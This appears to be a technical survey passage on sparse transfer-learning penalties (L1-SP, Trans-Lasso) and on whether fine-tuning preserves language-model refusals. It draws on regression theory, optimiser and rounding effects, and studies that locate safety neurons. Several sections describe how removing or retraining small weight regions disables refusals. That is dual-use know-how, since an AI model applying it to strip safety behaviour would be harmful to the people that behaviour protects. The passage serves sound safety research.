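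Li, Cai and Li prefer a small L1 norm to exact sparsity because it may be unrealistic to expect two populations to have exactly the same coefficients for most features, and because exact sparsity depends on how analysts scale the data. Suppose the source coefficients are (2, 4, 1) and the target's are (2, 4, 0), which differ in one place. If an analyst halves the target's outcomes to standardise them, its coefficients become (1, 2, 0) and all three differ. In half of Li, Cai and Li's simulations, 250 of the 500 coefficients differed, mostly by tiny amounts, and Trans-Lasso still benefited from useful sources. The estimated correction δ can have many exact zeros even when the true difference has few, so these zeros are not evidence that the true difference is sparse.

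In a test on real data, Trans-Lasso predicted the activity of a gene called JAM2 from 1,079 other genes. Each target brain tissue had between 126 and 237 samples, and other tissues supplied nearly 15,000 on average. Its prediction error was on average 17% lower than that of a lasso fitted to the target tissue alone.

A forerunner, the data-shared lasso of Gross and Tibshirani (2016), fits shared and group-specific coefficients in one step. *Tissue-aware elastic net decomposition reveals shared and lineage-specific drug response biomarkers* adapts it to predict how different tissues respond to drugs. Each tissue's coefficients are the sum of a shared part and a tissue-specific deviation, with a different penalty on each. L1-SP is the special case in which the shared part stays fixed at the reference and only the deviation can change.

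### How strong the pull should be

*Adaptive Lasso, Transfer Lasso, and Beyond* (Takada and Fujisawa, 2023) gives the two pulls separate strengths and studies what happens as the datasets grow. The result depends on how fast the pulls shrink compared with the noise in the average gradient, which shrinks like 1/√n. If the pull towards the source shrinks more slowly than that and dominates the pull towards zero, the estimate's error falls at the source's rate, 1/√m, where m is the number of source observations. The truly nonzero coefficients also stay exactly at their source values with a probability that tends to 1. If both pulls shrink at least as fast as 1/√n, the error falls only like 1/√n, and there is no such guarantee for these coefficients.

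Freezing coefficients works here because the theory assumes that the source estimate converges to the target's true coefficients. The theory also assumes a fixed number of features. Takada and Fujisawa leave the theory of a misspecified source estimate mostly to future work. For a source that does not improve with more data, they show that the method can identify which coefficients are nonzero and which have changed, but only when the two pulls are nearly equal, the coefficients that differ are exactly the nonzero ones, and the source overestimates each of them while getting its sign right. A safety-tuned model is a fixed reference, so it falls under this second case, and it is very unlikely to meet these conditions.

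Okajima and Obuchi (2024), in *Transfer Learning in ℓ1 Regularized Regression*, separate the use of a source's coefficient values from the use of its list of which coefficients are nonzero. They calculated prediction error with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and simulations with 16,000 features agreed well. With 0.2 target observations per feature, using the source's values in full, as Trans-Lasso does, was close to optimal. With 0.6 per feature, using only the list was best. That list would be little help in a network, where almost every weight is nonzero. So with plenty of fine-tuning data, tuning the penalty for the new task alone may well result in a weak pull towards the reference.

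### When the source does harm

Using a source can be worse than ignoring it, which statisticians call negative transfer. Wycoff, Arab and Singh (2026), in *Formal Bayesian Transfer Learning via the Total Risk Prior*, call preventing it one of the field's major open problems. *Transfer Learning for Moderate-Dimensional Ridge-Regularized Robust Linear Regression* (2026) reports it in theory and simulations for a method that does not assume sparse coefficients. Under the bound for Transfer Lasso, a wrong source slows convergence, but the estimate still approaches the truth as long as λ‖δ*‖₁ tends to zero.

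Trans-Lasso protects more actively against unhelpful sources. Li, Cai and Li hold back about half of the target data and use it to weigh several candidate estimates, one of which always ignores the sources. The resulting estimate is guaranteed to be not much worse than the best candidate. A naive version that treated every source as useful did worse than the ordinary lasso when few sources were useful. *Cross-Semantic Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) instead uses SCAD, a penalty that stops growing once a difference is large. In one of its examples, a coefficient with no counterpart in the source was estimated about as accurately as it would be without any source.

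These defences all weaken the tie to the source when it hurts performance on the new task, but safety fine-tuning may need the tie in just those cases. If fine-tuning on the new data rewards answering every request, a reference model that refuses some requests is a poor source by the standards of regression, and a method that guards against negative transfer would learn to discard its refusals.

### Which assumptions survive in a network

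Takada and Fujisawa write that their method applies to any parametric model, including deep learning. The penalty can be added to any loss function, but the theorems rely on assumptions that networks violate to different degrees.

The regression proofs assume a linear model, but a network's output is not linear in its weights. Each layer's output feeds into the next, so the effect of changing one weight depends on the others. Close to the reference model, the change in output is roughly Σ x_j·δ_j, where δ_j is the change in weight j and x_j is the slope of the output with respect to that weight. The slopes serve as the features. Whether fine-tuning stays close enough for this approximation to be accurate must be checked by experiment.

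**A convex loss.** This assumption also fails outright for a neural network. Ciuperca (2026), in *Transfert learning and adaptive LASSO quantile*, extends the two L1 penalties to quantile regression, which can predict a median instead of a mean, so the squared error is not essential. But the quantile loss is still convex, so every minimum is global. The theorems describe that global minimum, whereas the point where network training stops depends on the starting point, the learning rate and the order of the examples.

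The assumption of **a single true coefficient vector** also fails, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, gives a different list of weights but the same outputs. The total error ‖δ*‖₁ therefore depends on which of the equivalent solutions we choose. The natural choice is the one nearest the reference in L1 norm, but no one can compute it for a large model.

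**The restricted eigenvalue condition.** When there are more features than observations, some changes to the coefficients have no effect on any prediction, so they can't be ruled out from the data. For L1-SP, the condition requires a noticeable effect from every change that has at least a fixed share of its L1 norm on the coefficients where the source is wrong. The constant φ is the smallest value of ‖Xv‖₂²/(n‖v‖₂²) over all such changes v, where X is the table of features, and it must be positive.

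Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.99 and the source is wrong about one of them. Raising one coefficient and lowering the other by the same amount hardly changes the predictions, so φ is at most 0.01 when it could have been 1. The bound contains 1/φ², so it becomes at least 10,000 times larger. Even when the condition holds, it guarantees only accurate coefficients. *Discovery of sparse, reliable omic biomarkers with Stabl* points out that identifying the right variables takes stronger conditions. L1-SP may therefore change the wrong weights.

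In a network, the condition fails for at least some sparse changes. Each hidden neuron in Llama's feed-forward layers multiplies a gate by a weighted sum of its inputs. Doubling the weights in that sum and halving the neuron's outgoing weights alters about 8,000 of the model's 8 billion weights but leaves every output the same, so the change can't be detected from data. If those 8,000 are among the weights that need to change, φ is zero. Researchers could try to estimate φ for other sets of weights.

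Accurate predictions are easier to guarantee than accurate coefficients. When α = 0 and λ is large enough to dominate the noise, an inequality in Takada and Fujisawa's proof implies that the average squared gap between the fitted and true predictions on the new inputs is at most 4λ‖δ*‖₁. The bound doesn't need the restricted eigenvalue condition or exact sparsity, but it does need a linear model.

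**A sparse true difference.** Experiments on sparse fine-tuning give evidence on whether a network can learn a new task by changing few weights, but the theory requires the number to be very small. The bound for k wrong coefficients is of order k·log p/n. With 8 billion weights, log p is about 23. If each of 1,600 training examples counts as one observation, k·log p/n stays below 1 only for k up to about 70. Counting 100 tokens per example as separate observations raises this limit to about 7,000, which is still less than one weight in a million. This rough calculation ignores the constants and the scale of the features, but it suggests that the regression bounds would guarantee little about a fine-tuned model that had changed even 1% of its weights.

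### The guarantee covers the new task only

The theorems bound the estimate's distance to β*, the best coefficients for the new task, but they don't require β* to behave like the source on other inputs. So even if every assumption held, they would not show that fine-tuning preserves refusals.

In a simple example, a linear model scores each request and answers if the score is positive. It has two features, one that equals 1 for every request and one that equals 1 only for harmful requests. The reference coefficients are (1, −3), so harmless requests score 1 and are answered, while harmful ones score −2 and are refused. The model is then fine-tuned on harmless requests with a target score of 4. With λ = 0.2, L1-SP moves the first coefficient to 3.8 and leaves the second, which lowers the score of harmful requests, at exactly −3. Harmless requests now score 3.8, close to the target, but harmful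 ones score 0.8 and are answered too.

This example satisfies the assumptions above. The model is linear, the loss is convex, the true difference is (3, 0), and the restricted eigenvalue condition holds. The estimate is within 0.2 of β* = (4, −3), as the theory suggests. But β* gives a harmful request a score of 1, so a model with exactly those coefficients would also answer it.

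## Getting sparse changes in a neural network

The regression theorems describe the exact minimum of the loss plus the penalty, where many entries of δ can be zero. Training a network only takes small steps towards a minimum, and some update rules almost never make an entry exactly zero.

### Why adding the penalty to the loss is not enough

The obvious way to apply L1-SP is to add λ‖δ‖₁ to the loss and run gradient descent on the total. The penalty then adds λ to the gradient of any weight above its reference value and subtracts λ from the gradient of any weight below it. At δ = 0 the penalty has no single slope, and common software uses zero. Every weight starts at δ = 0, so the penalty has no effect on the first step, which moves every weight with a nonzero gradient.

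After the first step, gradient descent keeps missing zero. Suppose one weight's change from the reference model is δ, with task loss ½(δ − 0.1)², penalty λ|δ|, λ = 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.1. At δ = 0 the task gradient has size 0.1, which is less than λ, so the exact solution is δ = 0. But the first six steps of gradient descent from zero give 0.010, −0.001, 0.029, 0.016, 0.005 and −0.006. The penalty's gradient stays the same size however close δ is to zero, so δ keeps jumping across. A smaller learning rate makes the jumps smaller, but δ would still land exactly on zero only by coincidence.

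*Compressed Learning of Deep Neural Networks for OpenCL-Capable Embedded Systems* (2019) also notes that training a network with an L1 penalty may bring some weights close to zero but is unlikely to make them exactly zero. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, has the same problem because it follows a running average of past gradients. *GD doesn't make the cut* (2024) analyses a case where the gradient is always plus or minus λ, and proves that the running average is nonzero with probability 1 if the averaging constant is drawn at random. The weight therefore moves at every step.

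Setting the small entries of δ to zero after training would make the number of unchanged weights depend on an arbitrary cut-off.

### An optimiser step, then soft-thresholding

Proximal gradient descent handles the penalty separately from the task loss. With learning rate η and task gradient g, each training step has two parts:

1. Take an ordinary step on the task loss alone, u = δ − ηg.
2. Soft-threshold the result, δ = sign(u) · max(|u| − ηλ, 0), and set the weight to w⁰ + δ.

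*Flexible, Non-parametric Modeling Using Regularized Neural Networks* (2020) uses this procedure to get exact zeros in networks. In the example above, the ordinary step takes δ from 0 to 0.01. This is below the threshold ηλ = 0.02, so the second part returns δ to exactly 0, and the same happens at every later step. For a weight that would ideally change by 0.9, the first ordinary step takes δ to 0.09 and the second part reduces it to 0.07. After the next full step δ is 0.133, and it eventually settles at 0.7, the value that soft-thresholding gave for the same weight in the four-weight example.

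In practice, g is computed from a small batch of examples, so it varies from step to step. Suppose a weight's gradient alternates between −0.5 and 0.5. The average is zero, so the weight should not change. But with the same η and λ, δ alternates between 0.03 and 0, and whether the weight counts as unchanged depends on when training stops. Using larger batches or averaging gradients over several steps reduces this problem. The share of unchanged weights therefore depends partly on the training settings, even with the same data and the same λ.

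### What λ means under Adam

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradients and a running average v of their squares, and moves the weight by −η·m/√v. If the gradient is about the same at every step, m/√v is close to 1 or −1, whatever the gradient's size. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the ratio is close to zero.

If soft-thresholding by ηλ follows an Adam step, a weight at its reference value stays there as long as

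|m|/√v ≤ λ

Under plain gradient descent, a weight stays at its reference value when |g| ≤ λ. Adam can reverse which weights move. Suppose weight A has a gradient of 0.001 on every batch, while weight B's gradient alternates between 1 and −0.8, for an average of 0.1. Under plain gradient descent with λ = 0.01 and exact average gradients, A stays and B moves. Under Adam with λ = 0.2, the ratio of average gradient to root-mean-square gradient is 1 for A and about 0.11 for B, so A moves and B settles at its reference value.

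In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) use this rule for full fine-tuning in their experiments on hidden biases. They point out that λ is then relative to the size of Adam's steps, so it is not comparable to the same λ on a penalty added to the loss.

The choice between plain gradient descent and Adam could matter for refusals. Instruction data may push some weights weakly but very consistently towards compliance. Plain gradient descent would hold those weights at their reference values if the push is weaker than λ, but Adam magnifies consistent pushes and might let them move. No one seems to have tested this.

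The alternative is to rescale the threshold along with the step, using ηλ/√v for each weight. The √v then cancels and the condition becomes |m| ≤ λ, which is close to the original condition. *A General Family of Stochastic Proximal Gradient Methods for Deep Learning* (2020) derives exact proximal steps for optimisers that rescale each weight this way. These steps are simple for L1-SP because each weight has its own threshold. Freezing whole neurons with a group lasso is harder. *Structured Sparsity Inducing Adaptive Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2021) shows that the matching step for a group has no closed-form solution, so the training program has to approximate it numerically.

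### The cost of keeping the reference

Both versions need the reference weights at every step. Models usually come in bf16, a number format that takes two bytes per weight. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) gives the size of a bf16 copy as 14 GB for a model with 7 billion weights and 62 GB for one with 32 billion.

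Storing the reference weights adds modestly to the memory needed for full fine-tuning. A common setup with Adam takes about 16 bytes per weight: four for a 32-bit copy, eight for the two running averages, and two each for the bf16 working copy and the gradient. The reference adds two more bytes, or about an eighth of that total. LoRA already keeps the frozen weights in memory, so it needs no extra copy. The extra computation is also small. Li and colleagues found that L2-SP added less than 1% to the arithmetic in each training step for image networks.

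A sparse δ can save storage space. If 1% of 8 billion weights change, their new values and positions take up about half a gigabyte, compared with 16 GB for another full model. A company that maintains many fine-tuned versions might want sparse changes for this reason alone.

### The 2018 experiments on image classifiers

Li and colleagues seem to have been the first to test L1-SP on deep networks. They started from ResNet-101, a 101-layer image classifier, trained either on the general objects of ImageNet or on the scenes of Places 365. They then fine-tuned it on indoor scenes, on dog breeds, and on a collection of everyday objects called Caltech 256 with either 30 or 60 training images per class. Each run took 9,000 steps of gradient descent with momentum, which averages over past gradients but does not rescale each weight as Adam does. The results below are averages over five runs from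 the more similar source:

| New task | Accuracy with weight decay | Accuracy with L2-SP |
|---|---|---|
| MIT Indoors 67 | 79.6% | 84.2% |
| Stanford Dogs 120 | 81.4% | 85.1% |
| Caltech 256, 30 images per class | 81.5% | 83.5% |
| Caltech 256, 60 images per class | 85.3% | 86.4% |

So staying near the starting point improved accuracy on the new task itself. On Caltech 256, the gain was larger with fewer training images. This fits the regression theory, in which a good source helps most when new data are scarce.

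L1-SP and the group lasso did rather poorly in comparison. They usually beat weight decay, but did worse with Places 365 as the source and 60 Caltech images per class. Li and colleagues attribute these results to the optimiser, which works badly with a penalty that has a kink exactly where training starts. They also tried a method related to proximal gradient descent, but it gave poor results, presumably because it had no momentum. They settled on smoothed versions of the penalties and ordinary gradient descent, but some instability remained.

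This makes the 2018 result weak evidence against L1-SP. A smoothed penalty, such as √(δ² + ε²) in place of |δ|, has zero slope at δ = 0, so any nonzero gradient moves the weight, just as under L2-SP. The L1-SP networks in that result probably had few or no weights exactly at their reference values. A fairer test would combine soft-thresholding with momentum or Adam.

The scene network started at only 54.7% on its original task, so the 24.1 points it lost under weight decay were nearly half of its original accuracy. Under L2-SP, it lost 5.3 points. After fine-tuning on Caltech 256, the losses on the original task were 15 to 17 points under weight decay and about 4 under L2-SP. These measurements are the closest to the question of whether fine-tuning preserves refusals, but Li and colleagues report them only for weight decay, L2-SP and a variant that protects the weights to which the source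 task is most sensitive. The paper therefore does not show whether L1-SP preserves old abilities better or worse than L2-SP.

### Does ordinary fine-tuning already leave most weights alone?

L1-SP would add little if fine-tuning without a penalty already left most weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores or preferences for its answers. They found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. None of the models were trained with a penalty meant to produce sparse changes.

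These figures count two weights as equal if they differ by at most 0.00001. With a tolerance of 0.00000001, which is nearly the same as requiring exact equality, some of the shares are much lower:

| Model and training method | Unchanged within 10⁻⁵ | Unchanged within 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Tulu-3-8B, DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral-7B, PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
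| Eurus-7B, KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |

About a quarter of the Eurus model's weights had therefore changed, but by tiny amounts. A fixed tolerance is also stricter for large weights than for small ones. bf16 values near 0.001 are less than 0.00001 apart, so a weight of that size can move to the next value and still count as unchanged.

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts a weight as unchanged if it stays within a tolerance proportional to its size, which for bf16 amounts to exact equality. By this measure, reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left between 0.6% and 18.8%. The difference remains when both start from the same model. From Qwen3-8B-Base, reinforcement learning on mathematics left about 80% unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning on mathematics and code left 0.6%.

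Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text that resembles what the model would write. In one case, supervised fine-tuning on answers sampled from the model and filtered for quality left 91% of the weights unchanged. DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, left only about 7% unchanged when those answers were unlike the model's own. Adding a KL penalty, which discourages changes in the model's output probabilities, made almost no difference. The share of unchanged weights was 69.8% with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

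The supervised results are more relevant to safety because supervised fine-tuning weakened refusals in Cao and colleagues' experiments. Without a penalty, full supervised fine-tuning usually changes most of the weights.

### Zeros that come from rounding

Much of the sparsity of weight changes in reinforcement learning comes from rounding. The bf16 format keeps about eight significant binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the weight. Near 0.02 the gap is about 0.00012, so a weight in the middle of its rounding interval has to move by about 0.00006 before its bf16 value changes. At a learning rate of 0.000003, typical for reinforcement learning, that takes about twenty Adam steps in the same direction.

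In models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% had the same bf16 value before and after it. Similarly, *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that only 1.27% of the weights that moved in 32-bit precision changed after rounding to bf16. If the training program also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, small changes add up there until some are large enough to alter the bf16 value, which is why many more weights differ after a whole run than after one step. If it keeps only the bf16 weights, rounding discards each small change before the next step.

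Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in 32-bit precision. The models performed identically, but the weight changes were no longer sparse at all. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise found weak sparsity in 32-bit precision and the strongest sparsity in an 8-bit format. Zhu and colleagues removed most of the sparsity by raising the learning rate instead.

Rounding can make supervised fine-tuning look sparse too. In the first round of training runs in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026), which stored the weights in bf16, 77% to 98% of the weights never changed. In later runs with 32-bit weights, at most 0.001% stayed the same.

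Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding is only part of the explanation. They compared five models that started from the same weights and were trained with reinforcement learning on different data and with different algorithms. In one matrix, an average of 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. They conclude that training makes its larger changes in the same places each time and that rounding hides the smaller changes elsewhere. This is plausible, but rounding alone would produce some overlap, because in every run small weights need a smaller update to reach the next bf16 value.

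The changes are still exactly zero in the model that people use, since it runs on the rounded weights. But rounding hides a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight, so it can hide a change of almost 0.002 in a weight of 0.5 but only 0.00002 in a weight of 0.005. The threshold of L1-SP doesn't depend on the weight's size. Rounding can also slow learning. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) reports that at low learning rates, reinforcement learning in bf16 takes more steps to reach the same reward than in a 16-bit format with finer spacing, and attributes this to weights that stick at their old values.

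Anyone who tests L1-SP therefore needs a comparison run with λ = 0 at the same precision and learning rate. Without it, a result such as "90% of the weights did not change" might reflect the number format more than the penalty.

Rounding can also disable the penalty. In one L1-SP run, Feng and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00003 and λ = 0.03, so each step pulled a changed weight back by 0.0000009. That is less than a hundredth of the gap between bf16 values near 0.02. If the training program stored only bf16 weights, rounding would erase this pull at every step, and the penalty would never bring a changed weight back. Keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights avoids the problem. Storing δ separately also works, because bf16 values are much closer together near zero.

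### Exact zeros, tiny entries and low rank

People call a fine-tuning change "small" or "concentrated" when it alters few weights, has low rank, or alters each weight only slightly, but a change can have one of these properties without the others. Changing every diagonal entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, and nothing else, alters only 0.02% of the weights, yet the change has the highest possible rank. LoRA's changes have low rank but are rarely sparse. Even if a change alters each weight only slightly, the combined effect may be large, depending on how the network uses those weights.

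Mukherjee and colleagues found that the sparse changes from reinforcement learning had, on average, at least 99% of the maximum rank in each of four released models. Rounding may account for some of that rank, because it adds many weak directions. For two late training stages of the model OLMo 2, Altaf calculated that only 13% and 3% of the directions were stronger than rounding alone could produce.

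The answer also depends on how rank is measured. Altaf fine-tuned a small Qwen model on instructions and counted the directions in the resulting change that were at least 1% as strong as the strongest one. By this count, the change had 97% of full rank, close to the 99.6% of a random matrix. But its stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, was 4.5 times lower than that of a random matrix. Both results are correct because the change had a few strong directions and a very long tail of weak ones.

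Fine-tuning without a penalty also makes a larger change than the task needs. In the safety-training experiments of *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, a rank-1 LoRA made a 14-billion-weight model about as safe as full fine-tuning did, although the changes from full fine-tuning had a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. Supervised fine-tuning might likewise change nearly every weight even if changing a few would teach the task equally well. A penalty could therefore help, but the LoRA result is not evidence that L1-SP would find such a sparse change.

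L1-SP acts on each weight separately, so we shouldn't expect it to lower rank. Feng and colleagues measured an effective rank, averaged over matrices, of about 1,010 after full fine-tuning without a penalty and about 1,240 with L1-SP. Each figure comes from a single run at one setting, so the increase may not mean much, but the results show no sign of a low-rank change.

### Diff pruning and fixed masks

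L1-SP shrinks the changes it keeps, as when 0.9 became 0.7. Diff pruning avoids this by penalising the number of changed weights instead of the size of the changes. Each entry of δ has a gate that can set it to exactly zero, and training adjusts the gates along with the changes, using a smooth approximation to the count. The gates add extra numbers to train and store.

An even simpler method is a fixed mask, where we choose before training which weights may change and freeze the rest. Mukherjee and colleagues first ran reinforcement learning on all the weights, then started again and trained only those that had changed. On mathematics problems the restricted model scored 72.2%, compared with 69.8% for the model trained on all the weights. In a second experiment, which used DPO, the restricted model averaged 41.9% on a set of reasoning tests, compared with 40.3%. Every weight in the restricted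 model ended within 0.0001 of its value in the other model, but this is a loose tolerance, because at the learning rate they used a weight needs about 200 Adam steps in one direction to move that far. Choosing a mask this way requires a full training run first, so it saves nothing unless the mask can be reused.

Results depend heavily on which weights the mask allows to change. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked poorly when it could change only the weights most important to each matrix's strongest directions. Training small weights outside those directions worked almost as well as training every weight. In the image experiments, freezing the early layers worked better than weight decay, but no number of frozen layers beat L2-SP with every layer trainable.

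With L1-SP, the new task's gradients determine which weights stay fixed. Developers can choose a mask using other information, so they could freeze the weights that carry the safety behaviour if they can find them.

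## Where safety behaviour sits in the weights

Developers can freeze the weights behind a model's refusals only if those weights form a group that researchers can find. Whether they do also matters for L1-SP, although safety plays no part in which weights it leaves unchanged. If refusals depended on a small set of weights that nothing else used, L1-SP might well leave nearly all of them unchanged. If refusals depend on weights throughout the network, or on weights that ordinary tasks also use, fine-tuning could weaken refusals while changing few weights overall.

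### Small regions whose removal breaks refusals

The best-known evidence for a small safety region comes from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They scored each weight in two Llama-2-chat models for its importance to refusing harmful requests and, separately, to following ordinary instructions. About 3% of the weights mattered for refusals but much less for anything else. Setting these to zero raised the harmful-answer rate from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six ordinary tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. They also looked at directions within each weight matrix and found that about 2.5% of the ranks (fewer than 100 of 4,096) played a similar role.

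Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, count a whole row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron. In three chat models, they switched off the neurons that were active for every request in a set of harmful requests, about 0.5% of the total. They tested the models on a separate set of requests. The average harmful-answer rate rose from 4% to 87% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 19% to 83% in Llama-3-8B and from 37% to 87% in Mistral-7B. Switching off the same number of random neurons raised the rate by at most three points. Switching off the selected neurons lowered average scores on general knowledge and school mathematics by one to three points.

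Other studies place the safety behaviour elsewhere. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) attributes over 90% of the effect of safety training to about 5% of neurons. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models*, point to consecutive layers in the middle of the network, where the model begins to distinguish malicious requests from normal ones.

| Source | Unit | Size of the region | Where it is |
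|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | single weights | about 3% of weights | in all layers, most distinct in the feed-forward parts |
| Zhao and colleagues | rows and columns | under 1% of weights | mostly attention, early layers |
| *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* | neurons | about 5% of neurons | feed-forward parts |
| Li, Yao and colleagues | whole layers | 5 to 9 layers | middle layers |

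These claims are hard to reconcile. Zhao and colleagues found 77% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety neurons in the attention matrices, while *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* searched only the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. It also reports that the neurons found by Wei's and Zhao's methods had little effect in its own check. The different units and search methods explain some of the disagreement, but we would expect more agreement if safety behaviour sat in one well-defined region.

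The removal experiments show that refusals can depend on a small part of the network. But they set weights to zero, which is usually a much larger change than fine-tuning would make. A small change to the same weights might have little effect.

### Refusal circuits before safety training

Even models without safety training refuse some harmful requests. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched three such models for a refusal circuit, a small set of feed-forward neurons that can produce refusals when all the other feed-forward neurons are off. The circuits they found made up less than 1% of each model. On a separate set of harmful requests, the full models refused between 16% and 48%. With only the circuit's feed-forward neurons switched on, the models refused every request, and with only the circuit switched off, they refused none.

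In all three models, switching off the circuit raised the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 33–48% to about 90%. Switching off the same number of random neurons raised it much less. This is better evidence that the circuit recognises harm than a refusal rate of 100%, which a network that refused everything would also get.

Yu and colleagues then confined safety training to the circuit and froze everything else. For comparison, they trained the same number of randomly chosen neurons. These are the harmful-answer rates on HarmBench, with the results after training averaged over four runs:

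| Model | Before safety training | Training the circuit | Training random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 50.3% | 5.5% | 20.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 34.0% | 11.3% | 19.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 5.4% | 12.6% |

Training the circuit clearly worked better than training a random set, and it caused less unnecessary refusal than ordinary LoRA. After Llama was trained to imitate refusals, the circuit version refused 1.6% of harmless requests and the LoRA version refused 18.8%. But LoRA did better on the unsafe requests in XSTest, another benchmark. It reduced the rate of harmful answers from 64.5% to 50.5%, while training the circuit reduced it only to 62%.

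For L1-SP, the result from training randomly chosen neurons may be more important. Training them cut the harmful-answer rate by 42% to 68%, although more than 99% of the model's neurons stayed frozen. A sparse change can therefore have a large effect on refusals even when its location wasn't chosen for safety. These experiments added refusals, but a sparse change that teaches a new task might remove them just as easily.

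The circuits also aren't unique. When Yu and colleagues repeated the search on the same model, the circuits from different runs had an average overlap of 0.26, so two circuits of equal size share about 41% of their neurons. Each could still produce refusals by itself. The circuit also changed during safety training, and after the first several checkpoints its overlap with the original circuit had dropped to about 0.6.

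These results suggest limited redundancy. If the two circuits were fully independent, switching off one would leave the other to produce refusals. Refusals disappeared, so the neurons that the circuits share may be essential. *NeST* (2026) strengthens refusals by training only selected safety neurons and freezing the rest, with harmless examples in the training data to limit unnecessary refusals. It doesn't depend on finding a unique circuit either.

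### Do different datasets find the same region?

If a safety region is a property of the model, searches with different sets of harmful requests should find roughly the same weights. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this for four published search methods in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, using ten datasets for most comparisons.

The measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the number of weights that every dataset picks out divided by the number that at least one picks out. Suppose one dataset picks out weights 1 to 4 and another picks out weights 3 to 6. They share two weights and cover six, so the IoU is 2/6, or 0.33. If a third dataset picks out weights 4 to 7, only weight 4 is in all three sets, which together cover seven weights, so the IoU falls to 1/7, or 0.14. This happens even though the third set shares three of its four weights with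 the second. A high IoU is therefore hard to reach over ten datasets.

The ranges below cover several models and, for the single-weight methods, several region sizes. The last column gives the overlap after removing weights that also matter for ordinary instructions.

| Method | Unit | IoU | IoU without weights used for ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP (used by Wei and colleagues) | single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
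| Wanda (used by Wei and colleagues) | single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron (Zhao and colleagues) | rows and columns | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | entries of LoRA's thin matrices | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

In most settings the overlap was between 0.28 and 0.72. Li, Su and colleagues conclude that current methods don't find a stable region that is independent of the dataset.

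These numbers are still far above chance. Two random choices of 1% of the weights would have an IoU of about 0.005, and ten random choices would almost certainly have no weight in common. When SNIP picked the top 1% of weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the IoU over ten datasets was 0.29. The ten regions together must cover at least 1% of the weights, so at least 0.29% of the weights were in all ten. The regions seem to share a core set of weights, while the others depend on the data. But some of this agreement is automatic, because SNIP and Wanda both give larger weights higher scores, and a weight's size is the same whichever dataset is used.

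NLSR's very low overlaps may be less informative because they compare safety-relevant entries in LoRA's thin factor matrices, and two datasets could produce similar weight changes with quite different factors.

The overlap also depends on which datasets are used. Nine of the ten datasets came from one collection, and the tenth came from the original work on each method. For SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B, the IoU without ordinary-task neurons fell by only 3.3% when the last dataset added was the ninth from the collection, but by 23.7% when it was the original dataset. A developer who tested only similar datasets could easily think that the search had found a stable region.

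Regions also differ between languages. Zhao and colleagues found that the safety neurons for any two of five languages usually overlapped by less than 30%. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) found less overlap for languages with less training data. Strengthening the English safety neurons still made models safer in other languages, so the regions are not entirely separate. But a region found with English requests may miss many of the neurons behind refusals in Thai.

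Li, Su and colleagues could not fully replicate the layer-level method of Li, Yao and colleagues. The first stage compares the network's internal responses to harmful and harmless requests, and it gave consistent results on all ten datasets. The second stage locates the exact safety layers by scaling layers up or down and counting how often the model refuses harmless requests that look dangerous. Li, Su and colleagues could not reproduce those counts and found no unique set of safety layers across three datasets. They used GPT-4 to judge the refusals, so a difference in scoring might explain part of the failure.

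Because of the low overlap, a developer who freezes a region found with one dataset can't assume that it contains the weights behind other refusals. Protecting that region might still help, since two different regions might each contain enough of the relevant weights. Li, Su and colleagues present their results as a test of the methods' consistency, not of whether those methods make models safer.

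### Weights that serve both safety and ordinary tasks

The fall in overlap after removing ordinary-task weights is perhaps the most important result for fine-tuning. SafeNeuron's IoU on Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 0.62 to 0.16. If those weights had been spread evenly through the safety regions, the IoU would have stayed about the same, because the intersection and the union would have shrunk in proportion.

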